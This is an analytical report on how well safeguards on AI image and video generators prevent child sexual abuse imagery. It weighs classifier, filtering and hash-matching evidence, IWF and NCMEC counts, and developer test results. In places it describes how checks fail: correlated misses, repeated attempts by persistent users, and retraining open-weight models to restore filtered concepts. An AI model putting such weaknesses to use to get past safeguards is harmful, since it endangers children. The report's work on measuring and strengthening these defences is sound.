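# Can current safeguards reliably stop AI image models from producing sexual imagery of minors?

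## What the safeguards are and what "reliable" could mean

AI image generators make a picture from a written description or alter a picture that the user supplies. Many now make video too. The companies that build and run them use safeguards, or "guardrails", to stop a model or service from producing banned material. This includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is imagery showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a person under 18. People disagree about how well these safeguards work. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because people use "reliable" to mean different things.

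### Synthetic images and real children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. Its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) defines AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as any such material made wholly or partly with generative AI, including images of invented children and altered photographs of real ones. Legal definitions differ. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, UK law bans AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs, which it treats as photographs, and bans cartoons and drawings under a separate offence. Some EU member states do not outlaw AI-generated abuse imagery.

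AI-generated sexual imagery often harms identifiable children, even when no camera was present. Some offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, and IWF analysts often see new images of victims they already know. Others start from an ordinary photograph of a child they have met. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the offender was someone in the child's life. Blackmailers use such images to extort money or more pictures from children, and classmates pass them around schools.

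When the child is wholly invented, the harm is less direct, but it remains. The model may have learned from photographs of abuse. Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*, reported that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from real ones, so they can spend time looking for a child who does not exist or mistake a real child for a synthetic one. Some defendants now claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. IWF also holds that the material makes some viewers more likely to abuse a child in person, but this causal claim is harder to establish than the harm to a child whose face is in the picture.

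### The layers of protection

Developers can act before the model exists. In training-data filtering, they remove chosen kinds of images from the collection that the model will learn from, so that it does not learn to produce them. Known abuse images have to go in any case. Some developers remove sexual imagery more widely, because a model can combine things that it learned separately. (How much ability this takes away is a matter of dispute.)

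Filtering also illustrates a trade-off that affects nearly every safeguard. A check has a miss rate, the share of banned items it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, the share of lawful items it wrongly flags, and lowering one usually raises the other. Amazon chose to miss as little as possible when it scanned its training data for abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson who called the threshold "over-inclusive" and said that it produced a high percentage of false positives. False alarms in training data do little harm, since a model can lose some harmless pictures without much damage, but they are more serious when a service wrongly accuses its users.

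The next layer is training the model to refuse. The developer shows it many examples of requests it should turn down, until it declines similar ones by itself. The model learns a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so it may fail to refuse a request unlike those it trained on.

Two further safeguards sit outside the model. One checks the user's text and any uploaded picture before the generator runs, and the other checks the finished image before the user sees it. Both normally rely on classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories such as allowed and banned. The second check has the advantage of judging what the model made rather than what the user seemed to want. But it is difficult because it must determine whether the image is sexual and whether the person in it looks under 18, and near that age neither a program nor a human can be sure from appearance.

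Hash matching is older than generative AI. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM, then add its hash to an American list that technology companies may use. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to receive it. A company's software computes the hash of each file it handles and checks it against the list. Some kinds of hash also match resized or recompressed copies.

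Hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated image, because an image is added to the hash list only after someone has found it, judged it and recorded it. Better fingerprints or a longer list would not change this. Hash matching can still find known abuse images in training data and block a user who uploads one for the generator to alter. It can also slow the spread of a synthetic image once analysts have seen it, since the IWF adds realistic AI images to its own hash list. Judging a new image as the model makes it requires a classifier, which can make mistakes.

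The last layer deals with the user more than the picture. An operator can monitor an account for repeated attempts, close it and report its owner. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it, but using the hash list is voluntary. How useful a report is depends on what the company includes. NCMEC lists companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and omitted the information needed to locate the offence from more than half of them. The list includes Amazon's AI division and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, though NCMEC says reporting by both improved significantly in early 2026.

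### Hosted services and open-weight models

Which of these layers can work depends on where the model runs. The operator of a hosted service runs the model on its own servers and can check every request and result, so it can use all the layers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer's involvement. Data filtering and refusal training shaped those parameters, so their effects are included in the download. The checks on requests and results are separate programs, which the developer cannot make users run. There are also no accounts to monitor and no operator to send reports.

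Some operators that could run checks don't. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* describes numerous hosted websites that will turn a picture of a child into abuse video and have no safeguards. In 2025 IWF's analysts also found AI companion sites that could generate criminal images alongside sexual chats with simulated child characters. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that members of the public had reached these sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. Evidence that layered checks work at a careful company therefore does not generalize to all hosted services.

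### Three meanings of "reliable"

On the strictest meaning, a safeguard is reliable if the system never produces a banned image. People tend to use this meaning when they speak of making abuse imagery impossible. In IWF's account, the UK government's plan to let designated authorities test models also sets this standard, since it aims to ensure that models "cannot be used" to generate sexual imagery of children. A single banned image shows that a system fails the standard, but no number of clean tests can prove that it meets it, because the next request might still produce such an image.

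A second meaning of "reliable" is that ordinary users cannot obtain such an image and the operator catches those who keep trying. This allows for some failures. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) is closer to this meaning than to the first, since it asks for compulsory testing and safeguards to "make it harder for criminals" to abuse image generators, which is a weaker demand than making abuse impossible.

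The two standards can give very different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests for banned images in a year and its checks miss one in 10,000. It will produce about 100 abuse images, so it fails the first standard about 100 times. Yet a user who tries once has a 99.99% chance of getting nothing. A user who tries 1,000 times has a roughly 10% chance of getting at least one image, if each try is independent and the operator does nothing. If the operator closes the account after the fifth attempt, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. Account monitoring therefore matters as much as classifier accuracy under the second standard. An open-weight model can meet at most half of that standard, because it has no operator to catch users who try.

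In the third, legal sense, "reliable" means that the developer has done what the law requires. Legal duties differ between countries and are changing, but they mostly concern what companies do, such as reporting what they find. A company could comply fully with the American reporting duty by reporting every abuse image it became aware of, while its model went on producing more. A company could also break a reporting rule even if its model had never made a banned image.

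Much of the public argument uses evidence about one of these standards to answer a claim about another. A researcher who gets a single bad image out of a service has shown that it fails the first standard, but has shown very little about the second, which has to be measured with rates. A company that says it complies with the law may be telling the truth, but its reply doesn't address either standard.

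### What the counts of abuse images can show

The IWF's figures are the most often cited in this debate. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, of which 3,443 were videos. Still images then rose sharply, from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026), a report by the Belgian broadcaster BRF.

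Those numbers are slightly inconsistent. Subtracting 3,443 videos from 8,029 items leaves 4,586 images, which matches the total in IWF's own review of the year's images. The later figure is 74 lower, and the reason is unclear. IWF's totals shift a little from one release to the next. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gave IWF's January figures as 3,440 AI videos and 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, while IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* has 311,610 confirmed reports. The 74-image difference has little effect on the trend, since the rise to 6,310 is 40% from the lower figure and 38% from the higher one.

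The 2024 figures matter more. IWF gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 together, so subtracting the 2025 figures gives those for 2024.

| IWF counts of realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | about 6,994 | 4,586 (later 4,512) | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos | about 7,007 | 8,029 | – |
| Reports containing them | 193 | 491 | – |

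Still images fell by about a third in 2025, and video accounts for the whole of that year's increase. The 2026 rise is measured against a low year, but it is still steep, with nearly as many images in six months as in all of 2024. IWF suggests one reason for the swing: several openly available video models came out in 2025, and people who made still images may have switched to them. IWF does not record this switch, but its analysts say they have seen it.

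These are counts of what one organisation found. IWF notes that the video total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The number of items per report also varies, averaging about 36 in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, so a few large collections could change a year's total. The counts miss images that their makers never share. Other AI images are probably misclassified as real, since IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim. AI images made up about 1% of all the abuse images IWF acted on in 2025, which is likely an underestimate.

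The counts establish harm, with thousands of realistic abuse images and videos, many of them showing real victims. They cannot give any safeguard's failure rate. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many banned images a particular system produced and how many times people tried to get one. IWF's figures combine the output of every kind of system, including sites with no safeguards, and an image seldom carries a sign of which model made it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts the checks blocked. If one hosted service had made all 4,586 images of 2025, its failure rate would be about 0.5% on a million attempts and 46% on 10,000. The total could rise even while hosted services got safer, if offenders moved to models that they run themselves.

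American figures come largely from companies, but they don't fill the gap. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. But 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing that police could act on. Amazon had matched files in its training data against lists of known abuse images, and according to Stanford CIS (the university's Center for Internet and Society), Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. In more than 133,000 of the remaining reports, AI's role was unclear.

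One NCMEC category does cover attempts, with more than 30,000 reports of users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and adding a text prompt. It includes only attempts that a company noticed and reported, so a company with better detection will report more and look worse. OpenAI made roughly 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*. That could mean more offenders, more users or closer monitoring, and the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which.

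## The case that layered checks on hosted services can work

The company that runs an image generator can measure how often its safeguards fail, because it sees both what users request and what they get. Counts of abuse images can't provide that rate. People who think hosted services can be safe mostly accept that every check makes mistakes. They argue that an operator with several imperfect checks and control over user accounts can make abuse imagery very hard to obtain and catch those who keep trying. Such a service would be reliable in the second sense, which allows for some failures.

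### What an operator can do

An operator can put several checks between a request and its result. A banned image reaches the user only if all of them fail, so no single check has to be very good. Suppose one check misses 10% of banned requests and another misses 10% of the images that result. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, 1% of attempts get past both, and a third such check would cut that to 0.1%.

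The argument assumes that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes the system's safeguards and how the company tested them, provides enough numbers to test that assumption. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break any of its rules, including those on violence and sexual content. The generator made 685 violating images, of which the image check caught 598 and the prompt check 529. Two independent checks with those catch rates would together have missed about 20 images. The real ones missed 27, so their errors overlap somewhat, but the prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed.

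The overlap was even smaller in the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before generating an image. In that mode, both checks missed 58 violating images, compared with about 56 if their errors had been independent.

When an operator learns of a way past its checks, it can also fix the software on its servers for everyone at once, and no user can keep using the old version. It can switch off a whole feature too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that the company didn't allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children when it launched image generation in GPT-4o, and that it would consider later whether it could safely permit this. Such a rule spares the operator from having to tell harmless edits from harmful ones, although a classifier still has to recognise that the photograph shows a child.

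### What developers have measured

GPT-4o's image generator combined refusals by the chat model with checks on the request and on the finished image. Outside testers tried to get around these safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. In that test, 97.1% of the results broke no rule with all the layers on, compared with 95.5% without the chat model's refusals. With the refusals on, the system also accepted fewer permitted requests, 85.6% instead of 94.1%.

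OpenAI tested the checks on its video generator, Sora 2, by running them on outputs from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the checks blocked between 96% and 98.4% of adult sexual content. The card describes dedicated safeguards against CSAM but reports no results for them, and it says some violations may still get through.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of two versions of a later image model, again using prompts written to make the system fail. The table compares these results.

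| Test | What the percentage is a share of | Violations not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o images, outside testers' conversations | Test cases | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o images, prompts based on real-world use | Test cases | 6.8% |
| OpenAI, Sora 2, adult sexual content | Violating videos | 1.6% to 4.0% |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, all categories | Violating images | 3.9% |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, all categories | All images made in the test | 0.9% |
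| OpenAI, Images 2.5, all categories | Test prompts | 1.1% and 1.4% |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5, sexual content | Test prompts | 0.5% and 1.0% |

The last column is not evidence of steady progress. The two rows for Images 2.0 count the same 27 images, first as a share of the 685 violating images and then as a share of all 3,112. When OpenAI retested Images 2.0 on the prompts for its successor, the rate of violations shown was 1.6%, nearly double the earlier 0.9%, so the choice of test matters about as much as the choice of model.

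A single layer's catch rate can also be misleading. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 itself turned most bad requests into harmless pictures, and 6.7% of its images broke a rule, compared with 22% in standard mode. The checks then caught a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode (87.5%, compared with 96.1%), perhaps because the remaining cases were harder. In both modes, the violations that got through made up a little under 1% of all images.

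The good results for sexual content in Images 2.5 come from a small test. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts. If so, one version of Images 2.5 showed one violating image and the other showed two, compared with four for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in how often unsafe images got through. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to nearly 3%, even for prompts like those in the test. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, where far fewer people are trying to break the rules.

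None of the rows covers children. OpenAI says in both Images cards that it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but it doesn't give the results. The rate for adult sexual content is a poor substitute. Requests for sexual imagery of minors face extra checks, which should lower the miss rate, but the system also has to judge age, which gives it another way to fail. Without the child-safety results, an outsider can't tell which effect is larger.

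Other developers have described their process more than their results. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialist teams separate from the model's developers designed and ran content-safety evaluations that included child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers a general-purpose model rather than an image generator, reports that the model met the child-safety thresholds required for launch but doesn't give a failure rate. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, writes that the image and video company Runway considers child safety at every stage from model development to users' generations. These statements are useful as commitments that a regulator could later hold the companies to, but they don't allow anyone to compare one service with another.

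### The first published results for a CSAM classifier

More direct evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI released a classifier for suspected CSAM, free to vetted organisations. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it on access-controlled material from past cases. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would find about as many abusive images as the existing tool while flagging 48% fewer images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If so, reviewers would have about half as many images to check.

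OpenAI also published a model card that documents how the classifier performs and where it is weak. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST provides free safety software and was OpenAI's launch partner, so it has an interest in the tool's success, but it has asked for such cards for some time.

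Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught between 84.5% and 90.3% of abuse images for most of the demographic groups in one comparison, but about 61% for the remaining group. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of children in that group is more likely to go unnoticed.

These miss rates are far higher than those in the system cards, and they are probably more informative because they come from actual abuse material. They are still reason to doubt that a modern classifier catches 99% of abuse images, even though they cover only one layer, which a service would combine with others, and don't measure how often OpenAI's own image generator produces CSAM.

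Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for making the gap visible and note that nobody can say whether competing tools do better, because their makers publish no comparable model cards. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for new abuse images are commercially available, and that two of them account for the vast majority of the third-party tools that platforms disclose. If several services rely on the same classifier, an image that it misses at one will probably get past it at the others. ROOST has begun independently researching how accurate these tools are, and OpenAI calls for shared benchmarks in its card.

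### Why some images get through

Checks rely on indirect evidence of what the law bans. The prompt check infers what the user wants from the words of the request. The image check compares a new image's pixel patterns with those learned from earlier examples and estimates how likely the image is to belong with the prohibited ones. Either check can therefore block acceptable material or miss prohibited material. More training examples reduce these errors, but new images keep appearing that differ from the old ones, and developers have limited freedom to make realistic test cases because producing the real material is a crime.

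Age is particularly hard to judge because appearance can't show whether someone near 18 is an adult. An invented person has no birth date, so the question becomes how old the figure looks to a viewer.

The GPT-4o addendum reports OpenAI's test of a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures by whether they show a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. In a test on close to 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 pictures of children, missing about 33. Of the pictures it labelled as showing a child, 80% did. It recognised only 77.6% of the adults. OpenAI explains that it tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so it mislabels some younger-looking adults. That is sensible, since the error usually results only in a refused edit. But the test covered detecting a child in an ordinary picture, and the addendum gives no accuracy figure for OpenAI's check on sexual content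 involving minors.

Outside checks also don't remove the model's ability to make violating images. In the Images 2.0 test, the generator in its standard mode made a violating image 22% of the time before the checks intervened. OpenAI filters its training data for explicit material, including sexual content involving minors, but a model can still combine things it learned separately. If the checks around a capable model fail, the user gets the image, whereas a model that lacked the ability would produce a bad picture or something else.

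Finally, a failure too rare to appear in a test of 3,000 prompts could still happen daily on a large service. People now make four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, or more than half a billion a day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### When almost every request is lawful

The effect of scale on false alarms is less obvious than its effect on misses, and an invented example shows both. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 seek banned material. Its check catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (Both rates are made up, and the first is better than OpenAI's new classifier achieved for any group in the comparison above.)

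| Invented example, one day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for banned material | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Lawful requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All requests | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

The check misses one banned request and flags about 10,000 lawful ones, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 flags, or about 1%, are correct. Most flags are wrong even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9% of lawful requests, because lawful requests outnumber banned ones 100,000 to one.

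This is why the share of correct flags can differ so much between a laboratory test and actual use. ROOST notes that OpenAI's model card explains this difference. Test sets contain a much larger share of positive examples than real traffic does. In OpenAI's test of its child-recognition classifier, more than a quarter of the images showed a realistic child, and 80% of the classifier's "child" labels were right. If one upload in 100 showed a realistic child and the classifier made errors at the same rates, only about 10% of those labels would be right.

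Real services can do much better than 1%. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at one company that tried OpenAI's new CSAM classifier early confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The 72% figure may be high partly because it covers only high-confidence flags. A service can set a high confidence threshold for reporting users and a much lower one for withholding images.

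If the check in the example blocks an image automatically, 10,000 people a day don't get a lawful picture, and most will just try again. If the operator closed an account and sent a report at every flag, it would accuse about 100 innocent users for every guilty request it caught, and almost all the reports police received would be wrong.

### Reviewers, accounts and reports

Human review is the usual way to separate correct flags from false alarms, but it is expensive. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the example's 10,100 flags take about 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Half a billion requests a day at the same rates would require more than 1,000 people, and the work exposes reviewers to traumatic images. A slower, more careful automatic check can first reduce the number of flags. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the correct flags, about 100 lawful requests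 and 98 banned ones would remain, few enough for people to review them all. Reviewers would miss one more banned request, although the operator could still block the image.

Counting flags per account helps even more, because false alarms tend to be spread across many users, while offenders make repeated requests. In the same example, suppose a million users make about ten requests each per day, and the 100 banned requests come from 20 people who make five each. If the errors are independent, a rule that sends any account with three flags in a day to a reviewer would catch practically all 20 offenders and about one lawful user every eight days. Nearly every account sent to the reviewer would belong to an offender, even though the check itself is no more accurate.

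Suspending accounts also limits repeated attempts, as in the earlier example of a user who tried 1,000 times. If a check misses 1% of prohibited requests, a user who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting an image. Suspending the account at the third flag cuts that chance to about 3%.

Assuming that errors are independent again makes the checks look more reliable than they are. Someone whose lawful work regularly resembles banned material, such as a maker of medical teaching images, could set off the same false alarm many times. This is a reason to have a person review the case before the operator closes an account or reports its owner. A check that misses one request is also more likely to miss similar ones, so a few offenders may collect no flags at all. That is a reason to use several different checks and to keep searching past activity after the operator repairs a fault.

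OpenAI roughly follows this logic, and its response depends on how sure it is. At the launch of GPT-4o's image generator, a confirmed match between an upload and the hash of a known abuse image led to a ban and a report to NCMEC. Humans have already judged such an image, which leaves little room for doubt. In November 2026, the company announced a more gradual response to people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning and directs the user to help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

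An operator has more difficulty acting against individuals who reach the model through another company's app, because it may see only the app developer's account. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes such developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. In practice, the app has to track its users and tell the operator which one made a request. Otherwise, the operator can only cut off everyone who uses the app or no one.

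A suspended user can also go to a different service. OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation so that they can alert each other to what they find. The programme helps only the companies that take part, and it has no effect on a model that someone runs at home.

Account enforcement may be the strongest part of the case for hosted services, but developers have published much less about it than about their filters. The only account suspensions OpenAI describes in the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 are for biological misuse. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, OpenAI says that it monitors for attempts to sexualise children and that its child-safety team reports all instances of CSAM. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of attempted generation show that companies catch some users.

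The system cards, though, report how often a prompt or an image gets through. They don't give the share of persistent users who obtain a banned image before the operator stops them, or the share who come back under another account. Operators could at least estimate the first share from records they already hold.

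## The case for keeping the ability out of the model

Checks on a hosted service can keep many banned images from reaching users, but child-protection organisations want developers to build models that can't make them. They call this "safety by design" and argue that a check added afterwards is too weak because anyone who gets past it can still use the model to make the images. Thorn (2024), an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, asks companies to design safeguards in "rather than retrofit solutions after harm has occurred".

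IWF made a similar argument in March 2026, when it linked today's highly realistic abuse videos to a period when developers didn't consistently build in safeguards from the outset. Besides compulsory testing, it wants a British law to require protections from the start of development. It also wants developers to use its list of more than 3 million hashes to keep known abuse images out of training data. The UK government likewise called for child safety to be "designed into AI systems, not bolted on as an afterthought" in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

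Both organisations claim that later checks are not enough by themselves, but neither wants developers to drop them. IWF also asks for content moderation, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of its programme's first year, lists hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts among the successes.

### Why removing abuse images is not enough

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is a white paper written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and some of the companies involved. It recommends that developers avoid sources known to contain abuse material, and that they find, remove and report any that still gets into their data. It also recommends keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

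The last request is there because image models can combine things they learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Position* with harmless photographs of faces. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none showing both features. The models could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, provided they had seen enough examples of each feature. By the same reasoning, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its training data never contained an abuse image.

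Removing either images of children or sexual content from the training data should prevent this, but each approach has drawbacks. A model trained without images of children is of little use for drawing a family or a classroom. Removing sexual content does less damage to most lawful uses, but someone has to decide what counts as sexual, and Kale and colleagues point to children's medical images as a case where the categories overlap.

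The white paper makes fairly modest claims about separation. It asks developers of open-source models for "best efforts" and says that separation makes misuse "more difficult". It also warns that overly strict cleaning could weaken a model's other abilities.

### What companies promised and what they have reported

Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to Thorn's principles in April 2024, and an eleventh joined in July. They promised to remove abuse material from their training data and to address the risk of having children and adult sexual content in the same dataset. "Address the risk" is looser than a promise to separate the two. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* does promise to separate them for the company's image, video and audio models. Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which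 leaves it considerable discretion.

The companies also agreed to publish their progress. The first annual report, in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers the year to April 2025. It compiles the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not audit.

Google said that it filters for abuse material at several stages. In 2025 it found instances in datasets it was preparing and reported them to NCMEC. Meta said that it filters every source except those that humans have fully reviewed and those from platforms with their own standard protections. In its one sentence on training data, OpenAI said that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI pointed to their existing transparency reports instead of answering the survey.

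Only Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, described separating sexual content from depictions of children. It said its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools were generally less accurate. But Metaphysic gets its data from the studios and has human moderators review every item, which a developer that collects billions of images from the web can't do.

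Some other companies may achieve part of the separation without calling it that. Mistral AI said that it removes all nudity from its image data, although it doesn't make an image generator, and OpenAI's system cards describe filtering out explicit material. None of the survey answers on training data includes a miss rate for abuse images, so outsiders can't tell how much abuse imagery remains in any of these datasets.

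Thorn says more companies need a way to deal with combination. It also warns that a filter built for adult pornography may miss signs specific to abuse material, so a company that relies on one may leave some of that material in its training data.

The principles remain voluntary, though Thorn is trying to turn them into technical standards. In September 2025, a working group it helped set up at IEEE, the engineering standards body, voted to send a draft to ballot. IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still lists the draft as a project. Thorn (2025) also announced a safety protocol written with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data as an unsolved technical problem.

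### Finding children in billions of images

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested one form of separation, in which the developer removes every image of a child from the training data. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

The researchers first tested whether a program can find the images that show children. They compared more than 20 automated methods on two sets of captioned images that people had labelled, one of about 10,000 and one of about 2,000. Some methods read the caption, some examined the picture, and some did both. The table gives the most sensitive method of each kind.

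| Test set and information used | Child images found | Images without a child wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First set, caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| First set, picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| First set, both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| Second set, caption only | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Second set, picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Second set, both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

On the first set, the best method found six more of every hundred child images than the best picture-only method, but it wrongly flagged about three times as many of the other images. When Creţu and colleagues ran it on the full collection of 2.3 million images that set came from, it removed 27% of them. Only about 7% of the collection showed a child, so roughly three-quarters of the removed images did not. The filter discarded more than a fifth of the images without children.

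The 94% figure is also close to a best case. The same method found an estimated 87% of the child images in the second collection, which was larger and had messier captions.

Even a filter that catches 94% of images of children can leave millions in a large dataset. If a developer collects two billion images and 7% show a child, as in the first collection, the dataset contains 140 million images of children. A filter that misses 6.1% of them leaves about 8.5 million.

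What a model learns depends on how many examples remain after filtering, which can't be worked out from the percentage removed alone. If a model needed 100,000 pictures of children to learn what a child looks like (an invented threshold), the 94% filter might well succeed on a collection of 10 million images, where it would leave about 43,000. In the collection of two billion, it would leave 85 times the threshold, and a filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of the pictures of children to get below it. Kale and colleagues consider it similarly unresolved whether removing even 99.9% of abuse images would stop a model from learning to produce them.

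The missed images may not all matter equally. A child in the far background of a street scene probably adds very little to a model's harmful ability. If the filter mostly misses pictures like that, it is more effective than the 94% figure suggests. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures contribute to the ability, so that developers can focus on detecting those. Human reviewers might also do better than the programs, but few companies could afford to have people review billions of images.

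### What filtering did to the models

Creţu and colleagues compared image models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data filtered to remove images of children. As a lawful stand-in for abuse imagery, they used a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this picture only slightly harder to generate, even when users had no access to the model's parameters. Someone who has the parameters can train the missing concept back into the model, even if the filter was perfect. The researchers conclude that current ways of filtering out children give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

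Filtering also made the models less useful for lawful purposes. They had more trouble with subjects related to children, or depicted them differently. Creţu and colleagues noticed, but did not measure, that filtered models more often showed a woman with a head covering when prompted for a mother. This change was unintended, and a developer might not think to look for it.

This is awkward for the safety-by-design view, because Thorn's white paper directs its request for separation at open-source models, for which the evaluation found no protection. According to Kale and colleagues, these models currently produce most AI-generated abuse material.

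However, the result covers only one kind of filtering. The researchers removed children from the data but left glasses in, which corresponds to removing children and keeping pornography. They did not test the equivalent of removing sexual content, or of trying to remove both, which would be closer to the filtering OpenAI says it does.

Glasses are also a much simpler addition to a picture than sexual conduct. Creţu and colleagues chose them because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. The researchers acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. Filtering could protect more or less than the test suggests, depending on how hard the real combination is for a model to produce, and the researchers can't lawfully check. Their test also covers only pictures with faces, and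 the people who judged the results sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child.

A proxy test like this gives better evidence of a filter's weakness than of its strength. If users can easily get the stand-in from a filtered model, that is good reason to doubt the filter. If they had failed, the filter might still have let through something nobody tested, and Creţu and colleagues add that offenders can be very patient.

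### What filtering can still do

Removing real abuse images from training data is worthwhile whatever the experiment with glasses shows. Kale and colleagues cite investigations that found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models. A company that trains on such an image uses a record of a child's abuse to build its product. The model may then reproduce that image, and is also more likely to produce abuse imagery in response to an innocent request.

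Abuse images are also much easier to remove before training. If a developer finds them in the data after releasing a model, the surest remedy is to train a new model without them, which can be prohibitively expensive. Kale and colleagues explain that researchers have methods for making a finished model forget a concept, but these offer only a probability that the model has forgotten it.

Supporters of filtering also have some evidence that it can do more. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cite research in which careful selection of training data kept unwanted abilities out of models and made them harder to tamper with afterwards. But that research was on language models. Creţu and colleagues tested image models directly and found no such resistance, so their result should carry more weight here, even with its proxy. (Rebecca Portnoff works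 at Thorn and is an author of this paper, the one by Kale and colleagues and the progress report, so the three are not independent assessments.)

The best argument for filtering on a hosted service is that it can work alongside other defences. Creţu and colleagues tested it in isolation and say that researchers still need to study it in combination. In the earlier invented example, a service misses 1% of banned requests and suspends an account at the third flag. If the unfiltered model produces the banned image in half of the cases that get past the checks, a user has about a 1.5% chance of getting one before the suspension. If filtering reduces that half to one tenth, the user's chance falls to about 0.3%. Someone running the models at home would need ten tries on average with the filtered model instead of two with the unfiltered one, and no operator would be there to notice.

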